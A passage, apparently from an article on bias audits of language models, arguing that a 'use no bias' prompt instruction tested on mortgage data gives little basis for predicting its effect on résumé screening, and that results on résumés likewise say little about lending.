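An employer could try the mortgage audit's instruction to "use no bias", but applying it to hiring is a larger change, and the audit gives little basis for predicting its effect. The instruction worked on a dozen lines of loan data that stated the applicant's race, in a test where Black applicants were at a disadvantage and nearly everyone was approved. A résumé prompt is longer, usually signals race through a name, and may include company text and a limit on interviews. In many newer models, the hiring gap also favors Black applicants.

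Failures don't reliably carry over either. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps, even with instructions in place, when they added details about a real company. Loan files don't contain material like a company's careers page, so the same instructions might work better there. An instruction's results on résumés, good or bad, aren't enough reason for a lender to adopt or reject it.

A lender could test an instruction on its own past applications, but it would have to repeat the test for each new model and each kind of decision, including interest rates if the model sets them.
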